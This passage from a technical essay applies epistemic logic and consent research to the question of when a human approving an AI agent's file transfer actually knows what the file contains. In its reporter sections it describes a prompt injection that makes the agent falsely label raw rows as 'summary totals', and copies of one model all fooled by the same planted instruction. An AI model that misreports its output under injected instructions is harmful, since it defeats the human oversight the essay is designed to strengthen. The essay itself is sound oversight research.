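If $\varphi$ and $\varphi\Rightarrow\psi$ are true at every point the approver can't rule out, then so is $\psi$, whether or not the approver thinks of it. So if the screen shows every invoice the agent read and the complete program it ran on them, the approver counts as knowing what report.csv holds, even if working it out by hand would take years. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the remedy as a balance between how far a model idealises people and how well they can reason. For approvals, this means asking for facts that the approver can work out from the screen, not just facts that follow from what it shows.

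### Four receipts and four approval screens

*Required Information Release* (Chong, 2012) extends a 2010 paper about programs that must reveal a confidential fact to someone. Most earlier research on information flow studied what a program may reveal, but sometimes disclosure is required. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires public companies in the United States to report financial details to the government, and a sealed-bid auction must reveal the winning bid. Chong's main example is a payment system that must print the last four digits of a customer's card number, and he considers four programs that might do this.

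One program prints 0 if the four digits form a number below 5,000, and 1 otherwise. Its output depends on the digits, but either output leaves 5,000 possible numbers.

Another prints every number from 0 to 9,999 in order. When it reaches the right number, it takes the digits from the card and prints them. But the printout is the same for every card, so the reader learns nothing from it.

A more elaborate program picks two large prime numbers and prints their product. It then encrypts the card digits, using the smaller prime as the key, and prints the result. The printout determines the digits, so by the standard definition the reader knows them. But to find them, the reader must factor the product, which takes impractically long if the primes are large enough.

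The program that works prints "Last 4 credit card digits:" followed by the digits.

| What the program prints | A similar approval screen | Does the screen determine whether the file holds totals? | Can the approver find out from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | "Small file" or "large file", where totals and raw rows can each be either size | No | No |
| Every possible number | "Attachments may hold summary totals or raw invoice rows", on every request | No | No |
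| Digits hidden behind a factoring problem | A log of 40,000 operations | Yes | Not in a reasonable time |
| A label and the digits | "Contents of attachment: raw invoice rows" | Yes | Yes |

The standard notice in the second row could pass a careless inspection, because the right words always appear somewhere on the screen. The facts are easier to learn from the log than from the factoring problem, since an approver reading one line per second would finish in about eleven hours, but few approvers have that much time.

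### Explicit knowledge

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, split a party's local state into data and a method for using the data. Given a fact $\varphi$ and the data $d$, the method $A$ returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The party explicitly knows $\varphi$, written $X_h\varphi$ for the approver, if the answer is "Yes":

$$X_h\varphi\;\text{ iff }\;A(\varphi,d)=\text{“Yes”}.$$

"No" means that the party doesn't know $\varphi$, not that $\varphi$ is false, and "?" means that the method can't determine whether the party knows it. A method is sound if it returns "Yes" only when the party implicitly knows $\varphi$ and "No" only when the party doesn't, so a method that always returns "?" is sound but useless. Without soundness, $X_h\varphi$ is only a belief, and an approver whose method always returned "Yes" would explicitly know everything.

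With the labelled screen, the approver can use the very short method of reading the words after "Contents of attachment". The approver then explicitly knows $T$ if the words are "summary totals", and $\neg T$ if they are "raw invoice rows".

The method has to be part of the local state because otherwise everyone would have a way to answer every question. At any moment, the approver either knows $T$ or doesn't, so either "always answer Yes" or "always answer No" gives the right answer, but that doesn't help an approver who can't tell which to use. Including the method also means that two people with the same screen can differ in what they explicitly know. Halpern and colleagues compare a blackjack novice with an expert, who may remember more cards and also draws better conclusions from the same cards. Similarly, an accountant might recognise a file of raw rows from its column headings when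 another approver wouldn't.

Explicit knowledge also solves the problem with the clock. According to Halpern and colleagues, a designer who writes "stop sending once you know the message has arrived" usually has a particular test in mind, such as an acknowledgement, and doesn't expect the sender to look for every other clue. They therefore propose programs that test explicit knowledge. In the approver's program, "if you know that the file holds only totals, approve" would become "if your method returns 'Yes' for $T$, approve". An approver who had never heard of the difference in timing would then no longer have to act on it.

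### Specifying how the approver learns a fact

Chong's specifications include both a fact $f$ and a way $g$ to learn it. $f$ is an expression about the program's inputs, such as "the last four digits of the first input". $g$ is an expression about the outputs that a particular user sees, such as "the second output". Either can be undefined, written $\bot$, if the necessary inputs or outputs haven't occurred yet.

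Let a trace $t$ be a record of the inputs and outputs so far, and let $t_\ell$ be the part that user $\ell$ sees. In slightly simplified notation, a program satisfies *weak required release* of $f$ to $\ell$ using $g$ if, for all starting values, all ways the users might behave and every trace $t$ that the program can then produce,

$$\text{if } g(t_\ell)=v \text{ and } v\neq\bot,\ \text{ then } f(t)=v.$$

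It satisfies *strong required release* if every such trace $t$ has a continuation $t'$ that the program can produce, with

$$g(t'_\ell)=f(t')=v\ \text{ for some } v\neq\bot.$$

Weak release means the method never gives a wrong answer. A program that prints nothing satisfies it, and so does one that prints the label and then, if the card number ends in 0, runs forever without printing the digits. An approval screen stuck on "Checking contents" for some files has the same fault. Strong release also requires that the user can always get the answer eventually. If approvers refuse whenever their method gives no answer, weak release is enough to keep raw rows from the auditor, but strong release is needed to make sure legitimate files don't wait forever.

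Fixing the method in advance makes violations easier to prove. To prove a violation of version 2 of the knowledge requirement, an investigator has to compare two moments of approval. Weak required release is a condition on single runs, so an investigator can prove a violation with one record of a screen that described a file of raw rows as "summary totals".

A specification should name both the fact an approver must learn and the method for learning it from the output. Suppose one company's screen shows "1" for raw rows and another's shows "1" for totals. Each screen determines what the file holds, but an approver who doesn't know which convention applies can't use either. If the specification doesn't name the method, the designer could also choose one that nobody can carry out, such as factoring. Chong therefore wants methods simple enough to put in a user manual or to be obvious from the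 output itself, and suggests limiting the number of steps, much as one might require instructions to fit on two pages. It is safest to underestimate what the approver can work out, unlike in most security research, where the observer is an attacker whose abilities it is safest to overestimate.

### Setting a minimum and a maximum

Some approvers shouldn't see everything, such as what each supplier charges. Chong handles such cases with *bounded release*, which has two parts:

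- **Minimum:** the program satisfies required release (weak or strong) for each fact on a "must learn" list, using the method given for that fact.
- **Maximum:** take any two runs in which the user, and everyone whose information the user may see, follow the same strategies, and every fact on a "may learn" list has the same value. The user must not be able to tell these runs apart from the outputs.

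The list of facts that must be revealed can be identical to the list of facts that may be revealed. A company that files reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, usually wants to reveal only what the law requires. The lists can also differ, as in poker, where some players may show their cards at the end of a hand but don't have to. One of Chong's payment-card programs always prints the last four digits and adds "Visa" if the first digit is 4, so it needs permission to reveal the first digit as well.

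The minimum depends on what a user can learn by a simple method, and the maximum on everything a perfect reasoner could infer from the outputs. Suppose a screen shows that one supplier's invoices total \$42,000, or \$30,000 without the largest, which must therefore be for \$12,000. If the approver isn't supposed to learn individual amounts, this screen breaks the maximum even if no approver ever does the subtraction. But if the approver were required to learn that amount, a designer might reasonably demand that the screen display it directly.

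Chong's definition of the maximum doesn't account for anything a user might infer from the program having stopped printing, because it treats two sets of outputs as the same if one is a continuation of the other.

The minimum an approver must learn can't exceed the maximum the approver may learn. If an approver must learn whether any invoice is above \$10,000 but may learn nothing about amounts, a program can satisfy both conditions only in the weak sense, by never giving the answer. The designer has to change either what the approver must learn or what the approver may learn.

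### What software can check

Chong's type system is a set of rules for checking a program's text before it runs. It tracks how confidential each variable is, which expression over the inputs each variable equals, what the program prints at each position, and which facts the programmer has marked for release. A program satisfies weak bounded release if it passes the check, the recorded outputs make $g$ equivalent to $f$, and every marked fact is on the "may learn" list.

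The check is cautious and rejects some good programs. It rejects the program that prints a label and the four digits, because the programmer hasn't marked the digits for release. It also can't always count the outputs inside a loop, so it might reject a correct screen that prints each material fact in a loop. The type system doesn't guarantee strong release, which would require further analysis to show that loops end and that the outputs eventually appear.

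For an approval screen, a successful check would prove something like "the second line always equals the contents field in the monitor's record". It wouldn't show that the record describes the file correctly, or that the approver looks at the second line, understands "raw invoice rows" or connects it with the user's restriction. In the proof, $g$ is a formula that always has the right value, but in practice a person has to carry it out. Only experiments can show whether people learn more from one screen than from another with the same facts.

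### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern (1988), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, offer another way to avoid logical omniscience. They give each party a set of statements that it is aware of and define explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness. The same definition for knowledge, with $A_h\varphi$ for "the approver is aware of $\varphi$", is

$$X_h\varphi\;\text{ iff }\;K_h\varphi\land A_h\varphi.$$

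The set can contain any statements, so someone may explicitly believe "$p$ and $q$" without explicitly believing "$q$ and $p$". This removes omniscience but leaves the modeller to decide what awareness means. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, finds four meanings in Fagin and Halpern's work, and each corresponds to a different problem with an approval screen.

| Meaning of "aware" | How an approver might fail | What a designer could do |
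|---|---|---|
| Able to entertain the idea | Has no idea what an "invoice row" is | Use familiar words |
| Consciously attending to it | Is thinking about a deadline | Put the fact next to the "approve" button |
| Has considered it in their reasoning | Never wonders whether the file matches its name | Ask what the file holds |
| Able to derive it within a given time | Can't get through the log | Display the conclusion |

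Someone can know a conclusion implicitly and be aware of it, yet still be unable to reach it. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, illustrate this with a geometry exam that asks "Is angle $x$ 30 degrees?" The answer follows from theorems that a student has learned, but she can't complete the proof because one of them doesn't come to mind. She knows implicitly that the angle is 30 degrees, and the question makes her aware of that statement, so by Fagin and Halpern's definition she knows it explicitly. By the same definition, asking an approver "Does this file hold only totals?" would turn the contents of an unread log into explicit knowledge.

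Kubono and Tojo change the definition so that a party can't distinguish situations that differ only in facts it is unaware of. The student then can't rule out a situation in which the missing step of the proof is false, and so can't rule out that the angle has some other size. But Kubono and Tojo deliberately leave out limits on reasoning, like those that make a chess player who knows all the rules miss a checkmate. Their definition therefore doesn't account for an approver who understands every line of a 40,000-line log but fails to work out what the lines imply together.

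Halpern and colleagues' definition suits the design of approval screens better, because the designer chooses the method and can check how long it takes. Halpern and Pucella recommend awareness when the method is unknown or doesn't matter, for example, when Alice wants to know whether an eavesdropper has decrypted her message but doesn't care how. An investigator who only wants to know whether an approver noticed the word "raw" is in a similar position.

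Some models of knowledge include impossible worlds, which contain contradictions that the person hasn't spotted. Someone who can't tell whether a large number is prime considers both answers possible, although one of them is contradictory. Likewise, an approver who hasn't read the log thinks the file could hold either totals or raw rows, although the log is compatible with only one. These models describe the approver's point of view well, but the modeller has to decide which impossible worlds to include.

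### Adding a time limit

A simple method can still take too long. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* calls explicit knowledge "feasible" if a party can derive it by rules that a computer can apply efficiently, for example in polynomial time. This standard is too generous for people. Reading a log takes time proportional to its length, which counts as very efficient, but the approver would still need eleven hours. A rule for human approvers should set a limit in seconds.

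*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) develops a logic in which $F_a\varphi$ means that evidence for $\varphi$ is available for a budget of $a$, which may be an amount of time, money or energy. Its rules for combining budgets can be applied to the time an approver needs. If an approver needs 10 seconds to find out who will receive a file and another 20 to find out what it holds, learning both takes 30 seconds. If the approver would find both facts in a single reading, the longer of the two times is enough. A separate time limit for each fact could therefore be misleading, because ten facts that take 30 seconds each can add up to five minutes.

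In this logic, a budget large enough to obtain a piece of evidence is also large enough to obtain any weaker evidence that follows from it. If opening the log takes one second, what the log implies about the file also counts as available within that second. A time limit for approvers therefore has to include the time they need to work out what the evidence means.

Let $B$ be the number of seconds an approver has for each request, and let $X_h^{b}\varphi$ mean that the approver's method, applied to what is on the screen, is sound and returns "Yes" for $\varphi$ within $b$ seconds. The designer gives each material fact $\varphi$ on the list $M$ a share $b_\varphi$ of the time, with $\sum_{\varphi\in M} b_\varphi\leq B$, and must make sure that

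$$\Box\Big(\mathit{request}\Rightarrow\bigwedge_{\varphi\in M}(X_h^{b_\varphi}\varphi\lor X_h^{b_\varphi}\neg\varphi)\Big).$$

This says that the approver *could* learn every listed fact in time. It doesn't say that they have done so, because the definition of explicit knowledge concerns what the method would return. An approver who clicks "approve" without reading a clear label therefore counts as explicitly knowing what the file holds. Halpern and colleagues suggest dividing a long computation among successive local states, and the same device works here. Suppose the approver's local state includes the conclusions they have already reached by the method, and write $\mathit{found}_h\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is one of them. The approver's part of the rule is then

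$$\Box\Big(\mathit{approve}_h\Rightarrow\bigwedge_{\varphi\in M}(\mathit{found}_h\varphi\lor\mathit{found}_h\neg\varphi)\Big).$$

Supplying the 40,000-line log now violates the designer's part of the specification, and ignoring a clear label violates the approver's. An approver who runs out of time must refuse or ask for more. Software can keep the "approve" button inactive until the approver has selected "totals" or "raw rows", but it can't detect which conclusions the approver has reached, and a guess between two options will be right about half the time.

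The value of $B$ depends on workload as well as on the screen. An approver who handles 60 requests an hour has 60 seconds for each. A screen on which the facts take 45 seconds to find complies at that rate, but not if the organisation doubles the number of requests without adding approvers, which leaves 30 seconds for each.

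## When reports may be false and certainty is out of reach

A label such as "Contents of attachment: summary totals" helps the approver only if it is true. Suppose the agent writes the label, and an attacker's hidden instructions can make the agent write "summary totals" no matter what it has put in report.csv. The same label can then appear in both the totals run and the raw-rows run, so reading it doesn't let the approver know $T$, the fact that the file holds only totals.

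An agent known to always lie would be as useful as an honest one, since the approver could read "totals" as "raw rows". *Communication Modalities* makes this point with a puzzle about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. What a listener learns from a statement depends on which types of speaker are possible. If the agent may be honest or may say anything, the approver learns from "totals" only that, if the agent is honest, the file holds totals.

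### Several reporters

Other programs could also report on the file. Assume that at most $f$ of them can be wrong in any run, though the approver doesn't know which. If $f+1$ report "totals", at least one of those is right, so the file holds totals. This holds at every point where the approver has received these reports, so the approver knows $T$. Only $f$ matching reports would not be enough, because all $f$ could be wrong. Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019), in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, call this a folklore result.

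With $f=1$, two matching reports are enough. But if there are only two reporters and they disagree, the approver can't tell which is wrong and has to refuse. Adding a third reporter solves this, because at least two of the three are right and therefore agree. In general, the approver needs $f+1$ matching reports to know the fact, and the organisation needs $2f+1$ reporters to be sure of getting them. Requiring $f+1$ matching reports keeps raw rows from the auditor, but with fewer than $2f+1$ reporters the approver may have to refuse legitimate files.

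Reports often reach the approver through other programs. Suppose two monitors inspect report.csv separately but send their findings through the same logging service. A fault in that service can falsify both, so they count as one report. Schlögl and Schmid (2023), in *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, prove that more than $f$ chains of reporters are enough if no two chains share a member. Their result applies to facts that stay true once true, so the reports should describe the exact version of the file attached to the request.

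The approver needs fewer chains once it has identified some of the faulty reporters. If $f=2$, it normally needs three separate chains, but after catching one faulty reporter it needs only two, as long as neither includes that reporter. A reporter reveals that it is faulty by sending something that no correct reporter would send in any run, such as an account of its own history that contradicts an earlier one, but a plausible lie doesn't reveal this. Schlögl and Schmid note that, in systems without a shared clock or limits on delivery times, no party can reliably establish that another is working correctly.

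### What replaces knowledge

The rule for several reporters assumes that the approver has really received their reports. But the reports all appear on the same screen, and an attacker who controls the screen could invent every one.

Kuznets, Schmid and their colleagues model such failures by allowing a fault to write false entries into a party's local state. If this can happen to any party, then no party ever knows that a particular event took place, even in a run where nothing goes wrong. This is because, for every local state, there is a possible run in which the party has that state but all of its entries are fake. They compare this to the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, in which all of the brain's experiences are artificial. *The Persistence of False Memory* (2020) extends the result to parties with perfectly synchronised clocks.

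Taken literally, a rule that requires knowledge would then forbid every approval. The researchers replace knowledge with a kind of belief that Moses first proposed in 1988. Let $\mathit{correct}_h$ mean that the approver, including the screen, is working correctly. The approver believes $\varphi$ if

$$B_h\varphi := K_h(\mathit{correct}_h\Rightarrow\varphi).$$

The approver believes $\varphi$ when $\varphi$ is true at every point where the approver has the same local state and is working correctly. These beliefs are always true while the approver and the screen work, so the rule "approve only if you believe $T$" keeps raw rows from the auditor in all those cases. If an attacker controls the screen, an approver can follow the rule and still approve raw rows, so the organisation has to protect the screen by other means.

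Kuznets and his colleagues use the word "hope" for what a party learns from a single message. A message from the agent that the file holds totals conveys

$$H_aT := \mathit{correct}_a\Rightarrow B_aT,$$

which means that if the agent is working correctly, it believes $T$. This is true of every faulty agent, so on its own it implies nothing about the file. But if it holds for $f+1$ reporters and at most $f$ are faulty, at least one of them is correct and has a true belief that the file holds totals.

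The approver's conclusion is still only as reliable as the assumed limit $f$ on errors. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) includes this assumption in its notation, using $K^{\leq f}$ for what a party knows if there are at most $f$ errors.

### Copies of one model

An organisation might try to satisfy the rule with little effort by asking several copies of one language model to inspect the file. A hidden instruction in the file that fools one copy can probably fool them all. So with ten copies, $f$ is 10, and the approver would need eleven matching reports.

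Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent that independence would imply.

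A standard formula expresses this as an effective number of independent reporters. If $n$ reporters have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models at that correlation can never raise the effective number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

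More capable models still tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as capabilities increase.

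Majority voting doesn't reliably help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of fifteen models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

These experiments measure judgments about text, and reporters on a file may do better or worse, but the results make it hard to justify a small $f$ just by counting models. The organisation should instead choose reporters that fail for different reasons. For example, a short conventional program that compares the number of rows in report.csv with the number of suppliers can't be affected by an instruction in a vendor's note. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found a milder version of this effect, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those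 of smaller open models.

### Average belief and the rate of success

If the approver can't be certain of any limit on the number of faulty reporters, they can at best have some degree of confidence that the relevant facts are true. Moses proved that a party who acts only when a condition is true must know that it is true. That theorem no longer applies in this case, but Zamir and Moses proved a version for rules that need to hold only with high probability.

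They define an approver's degree of belief in a fact, written $\beta_h(\varphi)$, as the probability that the fact is true given the approver's local state. Their main theorem, applied to the invoice case, is

$$\Pr(T\mid\mathit{approve}_h)=\mathbb{E}\big[\beta_h(T)\mid\mathit{approve}_h\big].$$

The left side is the probability that a file holds totals, given that the approver approves it. The right side is the approver's average degree of belief in $T$ when approving. To see why they are equal, group the approvals by what was on the approver's screen. Within each group, the degree of belief is by definition the share of files that hold totals. Averaging over the groups, weighted by their size, gives the share among all approved files.

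The theorem requires independence, in the sense that once we know the approver's local state, learning whether they approve tells us nothing more about $T$. This holds automatically if the local state determines the decision. It also holds if past events have already settled the fact, as with the contents of a finished file, even if the approver decides by tossing a coin.

The condition can fail if the fact concerns the decision itself. Suppose an approver decides by tossing a coin. Just before approving, the approver gives the fact "I am not approving" a probability of one half, but it is false whenever the approver approves. If "approving" means giving an approval that takes effect, the condition also fails for the filter described earlier, which silently cancels approvals of raw rows. If 99 percent of requests hold totals, every approval that takes effect is for totals, but the approver's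 degree of belief that the request holds totals is only 0.99.

Zamir and Moses's firing example, described earlier, shows how much an average can hide. Alice fires whatever Bob replies to her messages, and she can be in three different states when she does:

| What Alice receives from Bob | Probability | Her degree of belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing, because his reply got lost | 0.100 | 0.99 |
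| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

Her average degree of belief is $0.891+0.100\times0.99=0.99$, which equals the probability that Bob fires with her. The protocol therefore exceeds its 95 percent target despite the shots in the last row. If she did not fire after a "No", the success rate among her remaining shots would rise to $0.99/0.991$, or about 0.999.

These figures assume that messages are lost at random. Results are much worse if an adversary chooses which messages to destroy. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies parties who have a fixed number of rounds, $R$, to agree on whether to act. In the best method, one party secretly picks a random number from 1 to $R$ and includes it in its messages. The parties track how many layers of knowledge about each other they have built up, and they disagree only if the secret number matches one particular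 level. If the adversary can't see the number, the chance of disagreement is $1/R$, and the paper proves that no method can do better. Two approvers in this position would need 100 rounds to reduce the chance of a split decision to 1 percent.

### How often must the approver be confident?

An approver whose degree of belief is at least 99 percent at every approval will meet a 99 percent target, given the independence condition. But Zamir and Moses prove that a system can meet any target below 100 percent even if the approver's degree of belief reaches the target in only an arbitrarily small share of cases.

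Their construction adapts easily to approvals. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 requested files hold totals and the target is 95 percent. The screen shows "verified totals" for 10 of these 950 files and is blank for the other 990. The approver approves every request and so meets the target exactly. But when the screen is blank, the approver's degree of belief is $940/990$, or 94.9 percent, just below the target. It reaches 95 percent only for the 10 verified files, which are 1 percent of approvals. Different numbers can make this share arbitrarily small, but not zero, since an average can't be higher than every value in it.

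If the target is high, the approver's degree of belief must still come close to it most of the time. Zamir and Moses show that if the approved files hold totals with probability at least $1-\varepsilon^2$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ the approver's degree of belief when approving is at least $1-\varepsilon$. They call this probably approximately knowing.

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, a success rate of 99 percent implies that the approver is at least 90 percent sure in at least 90 percent of approvals. Otherwise, more than 10 percent of approvals would each have more than a 10 percent chance of error, and the overall error rate would exceed 1 percent. Guaranteeing that the approver is at least 99 percent sure in at least 99 percent of approvals would require a success rate of 99.99 percent.

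### What the theorem assumes

Zamir and Moses prove their results for systems with the following properties:

- **The system is finite.** Each run ends, and there are finitely many of them. An agent can't keep resending a report forever.
- **The parties share a clock.** Every local state includes the current time, so a party is never in the same local state twice in one run.
- **The parties share a common prior.** Before the run starts, they all assign the same probabilities to the possible runs, and these are the probabilities that determine the success rate.
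- **Each action happens at most once per run.** The modeller can meet this condition by numbering the approvals.

For human approvers, the common prior is the most doubtful of these. $\beta_h(T)$ is the degree of belief that the approver's information supports, not how confident the approver feels. Suppose an approver feels 99.9 percent sure that each file holds totals, when only 90 percent of them do. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it means we can't infer the success rate from how confident the approver feels.

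Nobody knows how likely attackers are to strike. Zamir and Moses handle choices without known probabilities by fixing those choices in advance. The theorem then holds separately for each possible attacker, but it can't be used to work out which one the organisation faces.

### Meeting a target without reading

Accepting a small risk of failure can save substantial time when several parties must act in a fixed order, as Livshits and Moses (2023) show in *Probable Approximate Coordination*. But a target success rate is a seriously flawed test of whether approvers are informed.

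Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests hold raw rows and the organisation sets a target of 99 percent. An approver who knows these figures but reads nothing has a degree of belief of 0.99 in $T$ for every request. If this approver approves them all, 990 of the 1,000 approved files hold totals, which meets the target. The approver also meets a stricter rule that requires a degree of belief of at least 0.99 at every approval, yet all ten files of raw rows reach the auditor.

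Now suppose a display exposes 8 of the 10 files of raw rows and never raises a false alarm. An approver who refuses those eight prevents four fifths of the violations, but the success rate rises only from 99 to 99.8 percent, since 990 of the 992 approved files hold totals. If the approver looks at the display and approves everything anyway, the rate is still 99 percent. Like Alice, this approver meets the target despite sometimes acting when certain that the action will fail.

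The success rate depends heavily on how often the agent makes mistakes. If an attack increases the number of raw-row files from 10 to 100 in every 1,000, the success rate of the approver who reads nothing falls from 99 to 90 percent. This approver can't notice the drop because nothing they see has changed. A statistical target alone therefore doesn't require an informed approver, or any approver if the agent is good enough.

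Raising the target only postpones the problem, because a better agent will eventually meet the new target without help. Zamir and Moses mention that a criminal court may convict only if the judge strongly believes that this particular defendant is guilty. If the police were so careful that 99 percent of defendants were guilty, a judge who convicted everyone without a hearing would be right 99 percent of the time, but would lack the necessary evidence about each defendant.

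A better requirement removes the agent's track record from the calculation. Let $\beta_h^{1/2}(T)$ be the degree of belief that the approver's information would support if totals and raw rows had been equally likely beforehand. The requirement is

$$\Box\big(\mathit{approve}_h\Rightarrow\beta_h^{1/2}(T)\geq 1-\varepsilon\big).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, whatever the approver has seen must be at least 99 times as likely to appear with a file of totals as with a file of raw rows. An approver who has seen nothing specific to the file is only 50 percent sure that it holds totals and must refuse. The display that exposes 8 of 10 bad files isn't good enough either. If 500 of 1,000 files held raw rows, it would raise an alarm for 400 of them. Of the 600 files without an alarm, 500 would hold totals, so the approver would be only 83 percent sure that such a file holds totals.

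| What the approver does with 1,000 requests, 10 of them for raw rows | Share of approved files that hold totals | Raw-row files approved | Lowest $\beta_h^{1/2}(T)$ at an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 99% | 10 | 50% |
| Sees the display, approves everything | 99% | 10 | 0% |
| Sees the display, refuses the 8 exposed files | 99.8% | 2 | 83% |
| Sees a display that exposes all 10, refuses them | 100% | 0 | 100% |

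The first three approvers all meet the 99 percent target, but only the fourth meets the new requirement. The requirement also limits the damage if the agent gets worse. An approver who complies with $\varepsilon=0.01$ approves raw-row files at no more than $1/99$ of the rate for files of totals, and so approves at most about 1 percent of raw-row files, however many the agent produces.

For a user who may knowingly accept raw rows, the rule should instead require strong evidence for either answer, as version 2 does. The approver's local state should include only what the approver has taken in, since otherwise an unread label would count as evidence. As with the earlier versions, the designer must require that the evidence reaches the approver.

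The calculation needs a separate figure for each way the agent might go wrong. A display might expose 999 of every 1,000 files in which the agent copied rows by accident, but none in which an attacker who has studied the display disguises raw rows as totals. If accidents are the only concern, a screen without an alarm is strong evidence that the file holds totals. It is no evidence against such an attack, so an approver who has to guard against one must refuse until a different check is available.

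## Testing whether people know before they approve

A designer can calculate how strongly the information on a screen supports an answer, but must test approvers to find out whether they have taken it in. Medical researchers have run such tests for decades, asking people who have agreed to join a clinical trial what they agreed to.

### What trial participants understand

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 of these studies. The table shows some of its averages.

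| What participants should know | Share who knew it |
|---|---|
| They may leave the trial at any time | 75.8% |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% |
| The trial has certain risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| At least one risk, which they had to name | 54.9% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% |
| Chance decides which treatment they get | 52.1% |

These figures cover one fact at a time, but under version 2 of the knowledge requirement, overseers must know every fact on the list. Tam and colleagues report on eleven facts that participants should understand. If the averages described a single group, at most 52 percent could know all eleven, and only if everyone who understood the hardest fact also understood the rest. If knowing one fact made a person no more likely to know another, about 1 percent would know them all. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

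Understanding didn't improve for any of these facts over 30 years, despite researchers' many attempts to improve consent. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* found that only 26.3 percent of participants surveyed in western Ethiopia understood that they were taking part in research, which is far below average.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) review 14 studies in *The reality of informed consent*. In one of them, 51.4 percent of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3 percent scored high on a test. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, also found a gap between how much people thought they understood and how much they did. An organisation would therefore learn little about what its approvers know from a box marked "I have read and understood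 this request".

Misunderstanding may make people more willing to agree. In *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research*, people read a consent form and said whether they would enrol a family member in the trial. Of those who answered both questions about the trial wrongly, 94 percent were willing, compared with 65 percent of those who answered both correctly. Ignorance may not have caused the difference, since people who read carelessly may also agree carelessly. Either way, a high approval rate isn't evidence that the people approving were informed.

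### Quizzes and explaining back

Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to help people understand what they consent to. They express the average effect as a standardised mean difference, which is how many standard deviations higher the average score was in the group that received the help.

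| Method | Average effect on understanding | Methods that helped significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler or better designed form | 1.73 | 9 of 22 |
| Longer discussion | 0.53 in the abstract, 1.03 in the results | 3 of 6 |
| Video or computer presentation | About 0.3, not significant | 5 of 16 |
| Quiz with feedback | Not calculated | 1 of 3 |

The large effect of better consent forms comes mostly from simulations, in which nobody was really deciding whether to join a trial. The effect was 2.23 in simulations but 0.57 in real consent, where the confidence interval just includes zero.

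The one successful quiz trial involved 100 elderly volunteers. Those who got any question wrong took the quiz again, up to three times, and the average score was 89 percent, compared with 69 percent without repetition. In the other two trials, staff asked patients with mental illness questions during the explanation and then gave them the right answers. Scores rose from 57 percent to 68 percent in one trial, with 24 patients, and to 67 percent in the other, with 32, but both were too small to rule out chance.

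Nishimura and colleagues warn that many quiz studies are hard to interpret because only people who fail the first test take a second. Some of those people were unlucky with their guesses, so their scores would tend to rise on the second test even if they had learned nothing. Others may have memorised the answers without understanding them.

In a related method called teach-back, patients explain the information in their own words and staff correct any mistakes. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* tested it on discharge instructions in an emergency department. Without teach-back, 49.0 percent of patients misunderstood or couldn't recall something about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments or reasons to return, compared with 11.9 percent of patients who had it. At a later follow-up, the figures were 53.1 and 34.1 percent, so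 the gap had shrunk by about half.

Other results are mostly favourable. The review *Teach-back* reports that the method was effective in 95 percent of studies, although most measured learning immediately afterwards. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a spinal surgery trial in which patients who took a knowledge test with feedback still scored better six months after their operations.

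The way information is displayed can also improve understanding. In *Medical graphics to improve patient understanding and anxiety*, patients awaiting a heart procedure answered 12.8 of 14 questions correctly if their consent information included a comic, and 11.3 if it didn't. The gain was 1.8 questions for patients with impaired cognition and 1.0 for the others. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* reviews 20 studies that compared electronic with paper consent, and none found that overall understanding was significantly worse with the electronic version.

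### What a test shows about the moment of approval

The knowledge requirement applies at the moment of approval, but researchers often test people at some other time. In Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review, the tests took place from before consent to five years after it. A patient who can't name a risk after five years may well have known several when signing. Tam and colleagues found that the later the test, the fewer people could name a risk. An approver's test should therefore come immediately before the decision, while the screen is still visible.

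Keeping the screen visible also changes what the test measures. All but one of the 14 studies tested memory, whereas an approver can look at the request while deciding. In the remaining study, participants could search the consent form for the answers. The share who correctly described the trial's benefits ranged from about 35 to 97 percent, depending on whether they found the relevant passage. By the formal definition, everyone holding the form knew the answer, but many lacked explicit knowledge of it because they couldn't find it.

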